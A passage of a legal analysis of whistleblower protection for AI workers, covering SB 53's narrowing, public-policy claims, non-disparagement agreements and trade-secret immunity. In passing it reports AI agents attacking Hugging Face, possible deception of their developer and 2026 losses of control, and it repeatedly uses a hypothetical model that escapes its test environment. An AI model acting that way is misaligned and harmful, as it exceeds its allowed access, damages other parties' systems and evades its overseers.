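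According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July version of the bill protected any "employee" of a large developer who reported a catastrophic risk. A separate provision barred developers from silencing outside firms that assessed such risks, or those firms' staff. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill.

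Between 2 and 5 September, amendments replaced dozens of lines, the San Francisco Public Press found. "Employee" became "covered employee". A comparison of the July version with the final law shows how much else changed before the bill passed:

| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a catastrophic risk | Any employee | Covered employees |
| Outside assessors | Developers could not silence them | No provision |
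| What they must believe | The company's activities pose a catastrophic risk | The activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducted or assisted by a model | Conducted by a model without meaningful human oversight |

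The lower casualty threshold made it easier to report a risk. The other changes made it harder.

It is not clear who asked for them. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talking with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic later supported the bill.

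### Was the narrowing justified?

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the law unfairly against their employers. He also said his group took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid being dragged into disputes. The Institute for Law & AI is critical of the law overall but sees one advantage in protecting only a limited group, because the people responsible for dealing with safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of risk and their reports should be better informed.

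Critics reply that workers in any job may notice a danger. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and told the newspaper that the narrower scope threatened transparency. Luskin objects that the law excludes consultants and external auditors who could be well qualified to report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said a worker would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

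Rosenberg overstates how much a worker has to prove, since reasonable cause is enough. But the critics have the better argument about who should be covered. The section already protects trade secrets by letting a covered employee take her information only to the government or to certain people inside the company. Letting a product engineer use the same channels would not give her a right to publish anything. It would probably produce more mistaken reports, but the requirement of reasonable cause already excludes careless ones.

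The case for a high casualty threshold is also weak. A threshold makes sense for deciding which companies must prepare for catastrophes, because preparation costs money. An employee's warning costs much less, and it may be needed before anyone has worked out how many people could die.

### The first year

The most serious known incident of 2026 exposed a weakness in the reporting duties. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has shown that the damage approached $1 billion. So OpenAI may have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in the way described in the fourth kind of critical safety incident. In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes that it is unclear whether that attack, or any other incident in the law's first year, met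 the threshold. She adds that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports.

An employee who sees her company keep quiet about such an incident may therefore not be seeing a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

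It is also unclear whether anyone has brought a claim under section 1107.1. Given their jobs, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed may well have been covered employees, but that alone would not protect them.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly figures on covered employees' reports, so the first set was not yet due in early December 2026. He must combine and anonymise the information, and leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets. The figures may undercount AI whistleblowers, because they have to include only reports that covered employees make under the new chapter. For example, a product engineer who reports a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5 need not be counted.

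Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53. On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would update it. The bill would expand the incidents developers must report to include losses of control like those of summer 2026, and would generally give developers 24 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. Bauer-Kahan says it would also strengthen whistleblower protections, though she does not explain how in her summary. The attorney general is one of the bill's sponsors, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

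## When will courts protect a worker whom no statute covers?

A worker whom no whistleblower statute covers may still be able to bring a public-policy claim, a lawsuit based on a rule that judges created. In most states, this rule bars employers from firing an at-will employee for a reason that violates a fundamental policy of the state. Such a claim might help the product engineer who learns of a dangerous flaw but falls outside SB 53's definition of a covered employee, because her right to sue does not depend on her job description. California's courts allow these claims only if the worker can connect her dismissal to a policy in the written law.

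### From perjury to aircraft parts

California's first case was *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959). A committee of the state legislature had called a union official to testify. According to him, the union's secretary-treasurer told him to make false statements. He told the truth, and the union dismissed him the next day. The California Court of Appeal let him sue even though his job had no fixed term. Perjury was already a crime, but the court thought the law against it would be much weaker if employers could dismiss people for refusing to commit it.

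Gordon Tameny had worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield for 15 years when it dismissed him. The company recorded the reason as incompetence. Tameny said he was dismissed because he had refused to pressure independent petrol stations into an illegal price-fixing scheme. The company accepted that an employee in this position could sue, but only for breach of contract. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held that he could also sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on a broken promise. A worker who sues in tort can seek punitive damages, which punish the employer, as well as compensation.

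In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court of California rejected Daniel Foley's public-policy claim but allowed him to sue for breach of an oral or implied contract. Foley, a branch manager at a computer-services company, had told a vice-president that his new supervisor was under FBI investigation for embezzling from a previous employer. The court ruled that this information served only the company's private interest. It reasoned that Foley and his employer could lawfully have agreed that he would keep such information to himself, so his dismissal did not offend public policy. By contrast, no court would have enforced an agreement that required Tameny to fix prices.

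Vincent Gantt, a sales manager at an insurance company, supported a colleague's complaint of sexual harassment. A jury found that the company forced him out partly because he would not lie to state investigators or withhold evidence from them. In *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992), the Supreme Court of California upheld his claim but ruled that judges may enforce only public policies "tethered to" a constitution or statute. The majority feared that judges might otherwise mistake their own preferences for public policy, and that employers would not know what the law required. Justice Joyce Kennard objected that the case did not raise this question. She also thought court decisions and professional codes of ethics could give employers just as much warning.

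*Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), decided by the Supreme Court of California, is the closest of these cases to AI safety. Richard Green inspected parts for a company that supplied Boeing and other aircraft manufacturers. He said the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection, and that he had complained to his managers and to its president. When the company closed its night shift, it dismissed him but kept some less experienced inspectors. No statute expressly protected his complaints, but the court let him base his claim on federal aviation-safety regulations, because Congress had authorised them to protect the public. It sent the case back without deciding why the company had dismissed him.

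The Supreme Court of California's *Stevenson v. Superior Court (Huntington Memorial Hospital)* (1997) sets out a four-part test, to which *Green* added regulations as a possible source. The policy must:

1. have a basis in a constitution, a statute, or a regulation that carries out a statute's purpose;
2. benefit the public, not just the worker or the employer;
3. have been well established by the time of the dismissal; and
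4. be fundamental and substantial.

Under *Green*, a worker who reported wrongdoing does not have to prove that it happened; reasonable suspicion is enough. But she must have lost her job. Gantt could sue after resigning because the jury found that the company had in effect forced him out. An engineer whose managers merely move her to a dull project will usually have no such claim.

### Can a warning about a lawful model pass the test?

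A warning that a model could kill many people clearly concerns the public, and preventing those deaths is clearly an important policy. In *Green*, the Supreme Court of California repeated an earlier statement that there is "no public policy more important or more fundamental" than protecting citizens' lives and property. The first part of the test is harder for the engineer to meet, because she needs a particular law that expresses this policy in a way that applies to her employer's conduct.

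Green nearly lost on this point. He had cited the Federal Aviation Act as a whole, and the appeals court found the relevant regulations itself. An AI worker cannot count on judges to do this, and there may be no such regulations for many AI models.

An engineer's warning about a lawful danger also fits poorly with the kinds of conduct that courts usually protect. *Gantt* lists four: refusing to break a statute, performing a legal duty, exercising a legal right, and reporting a violation. Her warning is none of these unless some law gives her a right or duty to make it. She could point out that the court in *Foley* described earlier cases as protecting people who disclosed "illegal, unethical, or unsafe practices". But the example of an unsafe practice was hazardous working conditions, which California's workplace-safety laws already addressed.

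*Green* helps workers most when a developer supplies a model for a regulated product. The company in that case argued that the aviation rules applied to manufacturers such as Boeing and not to their suppliers. The court replied that a supplier could undermine the policy behind the rules by shipping defective parts, even if the supplier itself broke no rule. Similarly, a developer might license a model to a maker of X-ray equipment and say that the model passed its accuracy tests, when one of the developer's engineers knows that it failed. Federal rules require the equipment maker to control the quality of the components it buys, so the engineer could argue that her employer is undermining those rules. That argument could be valuable to her because no federal whistleblower law specifically protects people who report unsafe medical devices.

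The analogy is weaker for a general-purpose model that nobody has put into a product. Green could point to parts that had failed a required inspection. The engineer in San Francisco has found that a model can escape its test environment, but no regulation sets a containment standard that the model has failed to meet.

A New Jersey case shows how a court might treat a worker who has no such standard to cite. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor at a drug company opposed plans to test a medicine on people because it contained saccharin, which she feared might cause cancer. The state's supreme court recognised public-policy claims for the first time and took a broad view of their sources, which could include a professional code of ethics. It still ruled against her, because no law or clear professional rule forbade the research and it regarded the dispute as a difference of medical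 opinion. An AI company could also describe many arguments about safety as differences of opinion.

California's criminal law may give the engineer a better basis for her claim. Section 502 of the Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access someone else's computer systems without permission. She could argue that a company undermines the policy behind this law if it keeps testing a model it knows can break out and enter other companies' systems. The company would reply that the section punishes deliberate intruders and sets no rules for containing software. If courts accept the attorney general's theory that poor containment is a public nuisance, she would have a more direct answer.

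### Does SB 53 supply the missing anchor?

Suppose a frontier developer dismisses a product engineer for telling her manager about a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law. She is not a covered employee, so she cannot use SB 53's rule against retaliation. She could argue instead that SB 53 expresses a fundamental public policy and that her dismissal violates it.

The text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives some support to a worker it does not cover. In it, the legislature calls whistleblower protections "key instruments" for transparency, names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and says that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". The Act also requires the Office of Emergency Services to let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so the legislature evidently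 thought that people other than safety staff could have useful information. The Act does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, and California had recognised public-policy claims for decades before it passed.

In *Green*, the Supreme Court of California acknowledged that section 1102.5 of the Labor Code did not cover Green, because it then protected only reports to government agencies and he had complained only inside his company. The court still treated the section as evidence that the legislature wanted employees to report such problems. The product engineer could also ask a court to use SB 53 in this way.

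The company's best reply comes from age-discrimination law. California's ban on age discrimination exempted employers with fewer than five employees. The Supreme Court of California held in *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994) that a worker at an exempt company could not use the ban to support a public-policy claim, because the exemption was "inseparable from" the policy. In *Esberg v. Union Oil* (2002), an employer covered by the ban had refused to pay for an employee's education, allegedly because of his age. The court found that the ban did not extend to such benefits, and that a policy drawn from a statute has the same limits as the statute.

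On this reasoning, SB 53's policy is to protect covered employees who report catastrophic risks, not everyone who does. The bill's history supports this reading, since the legislature changed "employee" to "covered employee" shortly before passing it. A clause in section 1107.1, as FindLaw prints it, also supports it. The clause preserves other employees' right to report violations under section 1102.5 but does not mention reports of danger. A judge could conclude that the legislature had considered people like the product engineer and decided how much protection to give them.

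She could answer that *Jennings* concerned an exempt employer, which had no reason to expect liability, whereas a frontier developer knows that SB 53 applies to it. That distinction is fair, but it does not apply to *Esberg*, where the employer was not exempt. *Green* also helps her less than it first appears, because the court based the claim on aviation regulations and used section 1102.5 only as supporting evidence.

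SB 53 is therefore a good basis for a public-policy claim when a worker's warning concerns something the Act requires, such as following a published safety framework or reporting an incident. The court in *Green* noted that a worker cannot usually base a claim on a company's internal rules, but it made an exception for quality controls that formed part of a legal scheme. A framework that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow should fall within that exception. However, section 1102.5 already protects reports like these. The public-policy claim may increase what the product engineer can win, but it probably will not protect her if she warns about a danger that breaks no law.

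It is even less likely to help someone at a developer below SB 53's computing threshold. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that their models might later need "additional legislation". This exclusion is close to the kind of exemption that defeated the worker in *Jennings*.

No court is known to have decided whether a public-policy claim can rest on SB 53 or on a warning about a lawful AI model. Workers have begun to bring cases that might raise related questions. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) includes a public-policy claim, and the law firm DDG says a former safety chief's suit against the robot maker Figure AI does too. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California let such a claim proceed toward trial in a case about driverless vehicles. But that worker, a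 roadside assistance specialist, had reported a dangerous street takeover, in which people block a road, rather than a flaw in the vehicles' software.

### New York, Texas and Washington

New York does not recognise a tort of wrongful dismissal. Joseph Murphy, an assistant treasurer at American Home Products, said the company had dismissed him for telling senior managers about at least $50 million in illegal accounting manipulations. In *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), the state's highest court refused to create such a tort and left the matter to the legislature, which passed section 740 of the Labor Law the following year.

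The court has since held to this position even for people whose job is to prevent misconduct. In *Sullivan v. Harnisch* (2012), it rejected a claim by a hedge fund's compliance officer who said he was fired after confronting the fund's chief executive about improper trades. An AI safety officer in New York who doesn't meet the conditions of section 740 therefore cannot bring a public-policy claim instead.

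Texas allows the claim only for workers who refuse to commit a crime. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said his employer fired him for refusing to illegally pump a boat's bilges into the water. The Texas Supreme Court let him sue, but required him to prove that his refusal was the only reason he was fired.

Five years later the same court declined to extend this protection to whistleblowers. The employee in *Winters v. Houston Chronicle* (1990) said he had told managers about inflated circulation figures, thefts and kickbacks at the newspaper, but nobody had asked him to take part. An AI engineer in Austin may therefore be able to sue if she is dismissed for refusing her managers' order to send falsified test results to a federal agency, but a colleague dismissed for reporting the falsified results to those managers cannot bring the same claim.

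Washington's courts are more generous, which matters because the state's main whistleblower statute does not cover Microsoft's or Amazon's staff. The state supreme court recognised public-policy claims in *Thompson v. St. Regis Paper* (1984), in which a financial controller said he lost his job for making his company's accounts comply with a federal anti-bribery law. The public policy behind a claim can come from earlier court decisions as well as from constitutions, statutes and regulations. In whistleblower cases, the court considers whether the employer's conduct violated "either the letter or the purpose" of the law, how serious the wrongdoing was, and whether the worker reported it in a reasonable way.

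For unusual cases, Washington uses a four-part test that the court adopted in *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996). The worker must show that a clear public policy exists, that dismissing workers for conduct like hers would jeopardise the policy, and that her conduct in support of the policy caused the dismissal. The employer can still win if it had an overriding justification. In *Gardner*, a company dismissed the driver of an armoured truck because he had left his vehicle, against a strict company rule, to help a woman whom a man was chasing with a knife. The court found a clear policy in favour of saving human life and ruled for the driver.

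An engineer in Seattle could rely on *Gardner* if she broke company rules to shut down a model that was interfering with a hospital's equipment. The decision would help her much less if she had warned that a model might do this next year, because the court stressed that the life of the woman in that case was in immediate danger.

| State | If she reports a danger that breaks no law | If she refuses to commit a crime |
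|---|---|---|
| California | Uncertain, and she needs a law to anchor the warning | Claim allowed |
| New York | No claim, though section 740 may protect her | No claim, though section 740 may protect her |
| Texas | No claim | Claim allowed if this was the only reason for her dismissal |
| Washington | Possible if the conduct offends a clear public policy | Claim allowed |

### Why contractors usually cannot sue

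The public-policy claim began as a limit on an employer's power to dismiss its employees, and courts have generally allowed only employees to bring it. A California appeals court held in *Sistare-Meyer v. YMCA* (1997) that an independent contractor could not bring the claim, even though her case involved the state's policy against racial discrimination. A company that ends a freelance red-teamer's contract because she reported a flaw therefore faces little risk from this claim, unless she can show that she was legally an employee.

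An employee of an outside testing firm is in a better position. She cannot sue the AI developer, which does not employ her, but she may be able to sue the testing firm if it fires her to keep the developer's business. SB 53's rule against retaliation does not bind the firm. She could still bring a public-policy claim, because such claims apply to employers generally and *Green* allows a worker to rely on rules that directly regulate her employer's customer.

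### When a statute displaces the claim

In some states, a worker cannot bring the public-policy claim if a statute already gives her a remedy. Courts in these states reason that judges created the claim to fill gaps, and that a legislature which chose particular deadlines and remedies did not intend workers to avoid them. In *Dudewicz v. Norris-Schmid* (1993), for example, an employee had lost his job after filing a criminal complaint about an assault at work, and the Michigan Supreme Court held that the state's Whistleblowers' Protection Act was his only remedy. The Act gives workers 90 days to sue, so a worker who misses the deadline may have no remedy at all.

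In New Jersey, an employee who sues under the Conscientious Employee Protection Act gives up other claims based on the same retaliation, including a public-policy claim. In Washington, by contrast, a statute blocks a public-policy claim only if the legislature meant the statute's remedy to be exclusive. The state's supreme court once rejected claims by workers at the Hanford nuclear site because a federal statute already protected them, but it abandoned that approach in *Rose v. Anderson Hay & Grain* (2015).

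California usually lets a dismissed worker bring a public-policy claim alongside a statutory one. In *Stevenson*, the Supreme Court of California allowed a public-policy claim for age discrimination because the state's discrimination statute did not make its remedies exclusive. SB 53's remedies are expressly in addition to those under other state laws, so a safety evaluator can sue under section 1107.1 and bring a public-policy claim over the same dismissal.

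### Why workers bring the claim anyway

Workers with a good claim under a statute often add a public-policy claim because it can be worth more. The civil penalty under section 1102.5 is small for a company worth billions. In tort, a worker can also seek damages for emotional distress and, if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud, punitive damages. Gantt's employer argued that workers' compensation, the no-fault insurance scheme for injuries at work, was his only remedy. The Supreme Court of California disagreed and left in place a verdict of $1.34 million, which also covered some of his other claims. Wisconsin, by contrast, allows only the remedies for breach of contract, such as reinstatement and back pay.

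The second claim can also help if a court reads the statute narrowly. If a judge decides that a security engineer is not a covered employee, for instance, her claim under section 1107.1 fails, but her public-policy claim may survive if it has another legal basis. The public-policy claim will still fail if she had no reasonable grounds for her suspicion. A worker who bases that claim only on section 1102.5 will normally lose both it and her statutory claim if she cannot show that the section protected her report.

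## Can confidentiality agreements and trade secret law block a report?

A company cannot lawfully use a contract to stop a worker from telling the authorities about a suspected crime. It has much more control over a worker who wants to warn about a danger that involves no lawbreaking, or who wants to tell someone outside government. AI developers routinely ask new staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which restrict what company information they may share. Some workers also sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. Both can bind a worker long after she has left the company.

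### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Business Insider points out that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

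Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. Time reported that the equity at stake was worth about $2 million, which he estimated was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was still not entirely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation documents, signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave the company wide power over former employees' equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the clause, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).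 Quartz reported that the company told CNBC it would also drop the clause from its standard exit papers, but would not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage and think the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. No court ruled on the agreements, so nobody knows how much of them OpenAI could have enforced. Several laws would have limited the agreements, but mainly where an employee wanted to report something illegal.

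### Reports to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to "impede" a person from contacting the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

A company can break the rule even if it doesn't silence anybody. In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no one whom the warning had stopped from speaking.

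The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any SEC reward, although the agreements let them report to the agency. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million the same year, partly because it would not release deferred pay to some departing employees until they confirmed that they had filed no complaint with the government. OpenAI did something similar with equity, since both companies made people sign to receive money they were expecting.

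In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers sent the SEC a letter asking it to investigate OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported their lawyer's allegation that the company's agreements prohibited employees from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any reward. Whistleblower Network News reported a further allegation that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August, concerned that the agreements might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

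The SEC is not known to have taken any action against OpenAI over the complaint. It usually keeps its investigations confidential and can close them without an announcement, so its silence does not mean that it found the agreements lawful.

Even a successful complaint would have helped only some of OpenAI's critics. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a statement by the whistleblowers' law firm, describes the contracts as blocking concerns about AI safety. But the rule covers only communications with the SEC about possible securities violations. The San Francisco engineer could rely on it if she believed her employer had lied to investors about containing its models. It would not entitle her to tell another agency or the public that a model was dangerous.

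### Contracts that courts will not enforce

Judges may refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy if the public interest against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing contracts. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), the owners of an oil well had hired surveyors who promised to keep their findings secret. The surveyors discovered that the well slanted under a neighbour's land and told the neighbour. The owners sued for breach of contract. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the promise would have helped conceal the taking of someone else's oil.

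Courts are also hostile to contracts that keep information from government investigators. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law was investigating sexual harassment at a drug company. The company's settlements with some employees forbade them to help the agency. Another appeals court upheld an order barring the company from enforcing those terms.

In both cases somebody had probably broken the law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law would have to persuade a judge that public safety alone outweighs her promise of confidentiality. She would have a stronger argument if a statute encouraged reports like hers. In New York or Illinois, she could cite the danger standard in the state's whistleblower law. It would make little sense for a court to forbid her employer to fire her for such a report and then order her to pay damages for making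 it. In California, a covered employee could cite SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent employees from reporting catastrophic risk, but the product engineer has no comparable statute.

California also forbids separation agreements that stop workers from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace" (Government Code section 12964.5, as expanded from January 2022). These acts include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the worker reasonably believes is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause that might restrict such disclosures must state in writing that the worker may still make them. The employer must also tell the worker that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least five business days to do so.

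Unlike most whistleblower laws, the section does not limit whom an employee may tell. A former employee who reasonably believes that her company deceived its customers could say so publicly without breaking a non-disparagement clause, though the company might argue that the deception did not happen "in the workplace". The section expressly lets employers protect trade secrets, as well as confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. It therefore does not cover a warning about a lawful but dangerous model.

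### Severance terms and the National Labor Relations Board

Federal labour law offers a different protection that does not depend on reporting a violation. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees, with or without a union, the right to act together over pay and working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, held that an employer can violate this right just by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms.

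The case concerned a Michigan hospital that had laid off eleven employees. In return for severance pay, they had to promise not to make statements that "could disparage or harm the image" of the hospital. The hospital appealed, and in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024) the Sixth Circuit upheld the Board's order because the hospital had also illegally bypassed the employees' union. The court left open whether the terms alone would have been unlawful.

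*McLaren Macomb* was still binding in September 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026), and no later reversal is known. But it may not last much longer. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reports that in April two Republican members of the Board applied the decision but said they were open to reconsidering it once there was a three-member majority to do so. James Macy's appointment in August gave the Board a third Republican. Nine days later the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed *McLaren Macomb* among the decisions she wanted it to overrule. The new majority has since overturned another precedent, on how far employers may discipline workers for outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

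In a brief to the NLRB, the general counsel proposes that severance terms should be unlawful only if they explicitly waive section 7 rights and are not narrowly tailored. A general promise never to criticise the company would probably be lawful under that test. The rule that applied before 2023 might have been less favourable to OpenAI. Under it, an administrative judge had approved the hospital's terms partly because they were voluntary and did not affect benefits the workers had already earned, whereas OpenAI's agreements threatened such benefits.

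Whatever the Board decides, section 7 gives limited help to AI workers. It excludes contractors and supervisors, and it generally protects employees only when they act together. Their complaint must also be about their own working conditions. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in the nursing home where they worked. The Board held that the Act did not protect the call because they made it out of concern for the patients. On that reasoning, the Act would protect a group of engineers who complain that they are working dangerously long hours before a launch, but it might not protect the same group if they warned that the model could harm the public.

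### The trade secret immunity

Trade secret law can make a whistleblower liable even if no contract does. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that trade secrecy makes many algorithms hard for outsiders to examine and that whistleblowers could help counter this. It describes Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk being sued for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

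The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers an immunity, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. A worker is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law if her disclosure meets three conditions:

1. She makes it in confidence.
2. She makes it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
3. Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

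She may also include a trade secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, so that the public cannot read it. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts covering confidential information. A company that doesn't can still sue the worker, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from her under the Act.

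The San Francisco engineer has trouble meeting the third condition because she cannot name a law that her company is breaking. If she sends her test results to the attorney general only because the model is dangerous, she is not reporting a suspected violation. A state law that protects reports of danger may not solve this problem. New York's section 740, for example, restricts what her employer may do to her because of a report, but does not mention trade secrets. She could argue that a lawsuit over a protected report is itself retaliation, but she would probably have to make that argument after the company had sued her.

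| What she does with her test results | Does the immunity apply? |
|---|---|
| Sends them in confidence to the attorney general because she suspects the company deceived its customers | Yes |
| Gives them to her own lawyer to find out whether the company broke a law she suspects it broke | Yes |
| Sends them to the attorney general only because the model is dangerous | Probably not |
| Gives them to an outside AI researcher to check whether she is right | No |
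| Gives them to a journalist | No |

The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI may help her in the third situation. If she reasonably suspects that poor containment is a public nuisance, as he alleges, she can say so in her report and claim that she is reporting a violation. She would be wise to do this before the company challenges her. If she raises the legal theory only afterwards, the company could portray it as an excuse.

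She might also argue that she has disclosed no trade secret, because the fact that a model can escape is of little use to a competitor, unlike the design of the test or of the model. However, a report that omits the technical details, which her employer can most easily call secret, may not convince an official that the danger is real. Danger standards also require the danger to be specific.

Her confidentiality agreement probably covers more than trade secrets. The immunity refers to liability under trade secret law and does not mention breach of contract, so a company could drop its trade secret claim and sue her for breaking the agreement. She would then have to persuade the court that public policy overrides the contract.

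### Taking documents

A worker who reports from memory takes less risk than one who copies files. The immunity protects disclosures but expressly does not excuse other unlawful acts, such as accessing files without authorisation.

Mary Cafasso, a scientist at a General Dynamics subsidiary, suspected that the company was defrauding the government. After learning that it was about to eliminate her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of its data, or tens of thousands of pages. She then sued under the False Claims Act, and the company countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled for the company on both claims. The court saw some merit in exempting whistleblowers from such agreements, but said they would have to show that they reasonably needed the documents for their case. Cafasso had copied files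 in bulk, including many unrelated to fraud.

Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, copied bank records, some containing customers' information, and reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators. The bank sued him. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a federal judge refused to reject his whistleblower defence before trial. Erhart said that he had chosen documents related to his allegations and feared that the bank would destroy evidence, and the judge thought a jury could find his conduct reasonable. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own case against the bank.

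Even Erhart spent years in court before he knew whether his defence would succeed. Giving the documents to a lawyer does not guarantee a quick end to a case either. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's cameras recorded an employee, Loftus, carrying out boxes of files, which he gave to his lawyer. When the company sued, Loftus claimed immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and asked the judge to dismiss the case. The judge refused because Loftus had not yet shown that he took the files solely to report a violation, and ordered him to hand them over.

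For an AI engineer, the safest evidence is usually a precise description that gives the name of the test, when it ran, and where the company keeps the logs. An agency that can demand documents can then ask for them. If she fears that someone will delete the logs, she has a better reason to copy the relevant pages, but not the whole archive, and certainly not the model's weights. Copying can also raise criminal-law questions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not break the main federal hacking law by misusing files that she is entitled to open. California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, is broader and can apply to someone who has valid access but copies data without permission.

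### Classified and export-controlled information

Criminal law protects some information, and disclosing it may be a crime even if the company gives permission or the whistleblower has good motives. Under the Espionage Act, giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it is punishable by up to ten years in prison. American courts have not accepted a public-interest defence. An engineer who works on a model for a classified network therefore needs to report through a cleared channel, such as the Defense Department's inspector general. Her own lawyer and some congressional staff may not be authorized to see the information.

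Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology abroad and can apply to information that is not classified. Wilful violations can bring up to twenty years in prison. Sharing controlled source code or technical data with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has similar status. An engineer could therefore break the law by asking a foreign colleague at an American university to check findings that include controlled material.

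Whether the rules cover a particular AI model depends on what it can do and on current policy, which has changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Technical data for military uses may be controlled under separate rules. A general warning that a model escapes its test environment is unlikely to contain controlled technology, but the code that lets it escape might.

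### How quickly a company can enforce a clause

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), signed a severance agreement in 2017 that included a non-disparagement clause and sent disputes to private arbitration. She published a memoir, *Careless People*, on 11 March 2025. The next day, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, to stop its further publication.

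Because the clause forbade disparagement, Meta only had to show that she had probably broken it and that the company needed urgent relief. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was accurate. American courts very rarely ban a book before a trial because the First Amendment restricts such orders, but private arbitrators enforcing contracts do not usually apply that rule. Her publisher had not signed the agreement and kept selling the book.

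Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee four weeks later. Its chair, Josh Hawley, said Meta was threatening her with $50,000 in damages for each breach. The order did not stop her from testifying, but it made it hard for her to discuss her book in public while its allegations were in the news.

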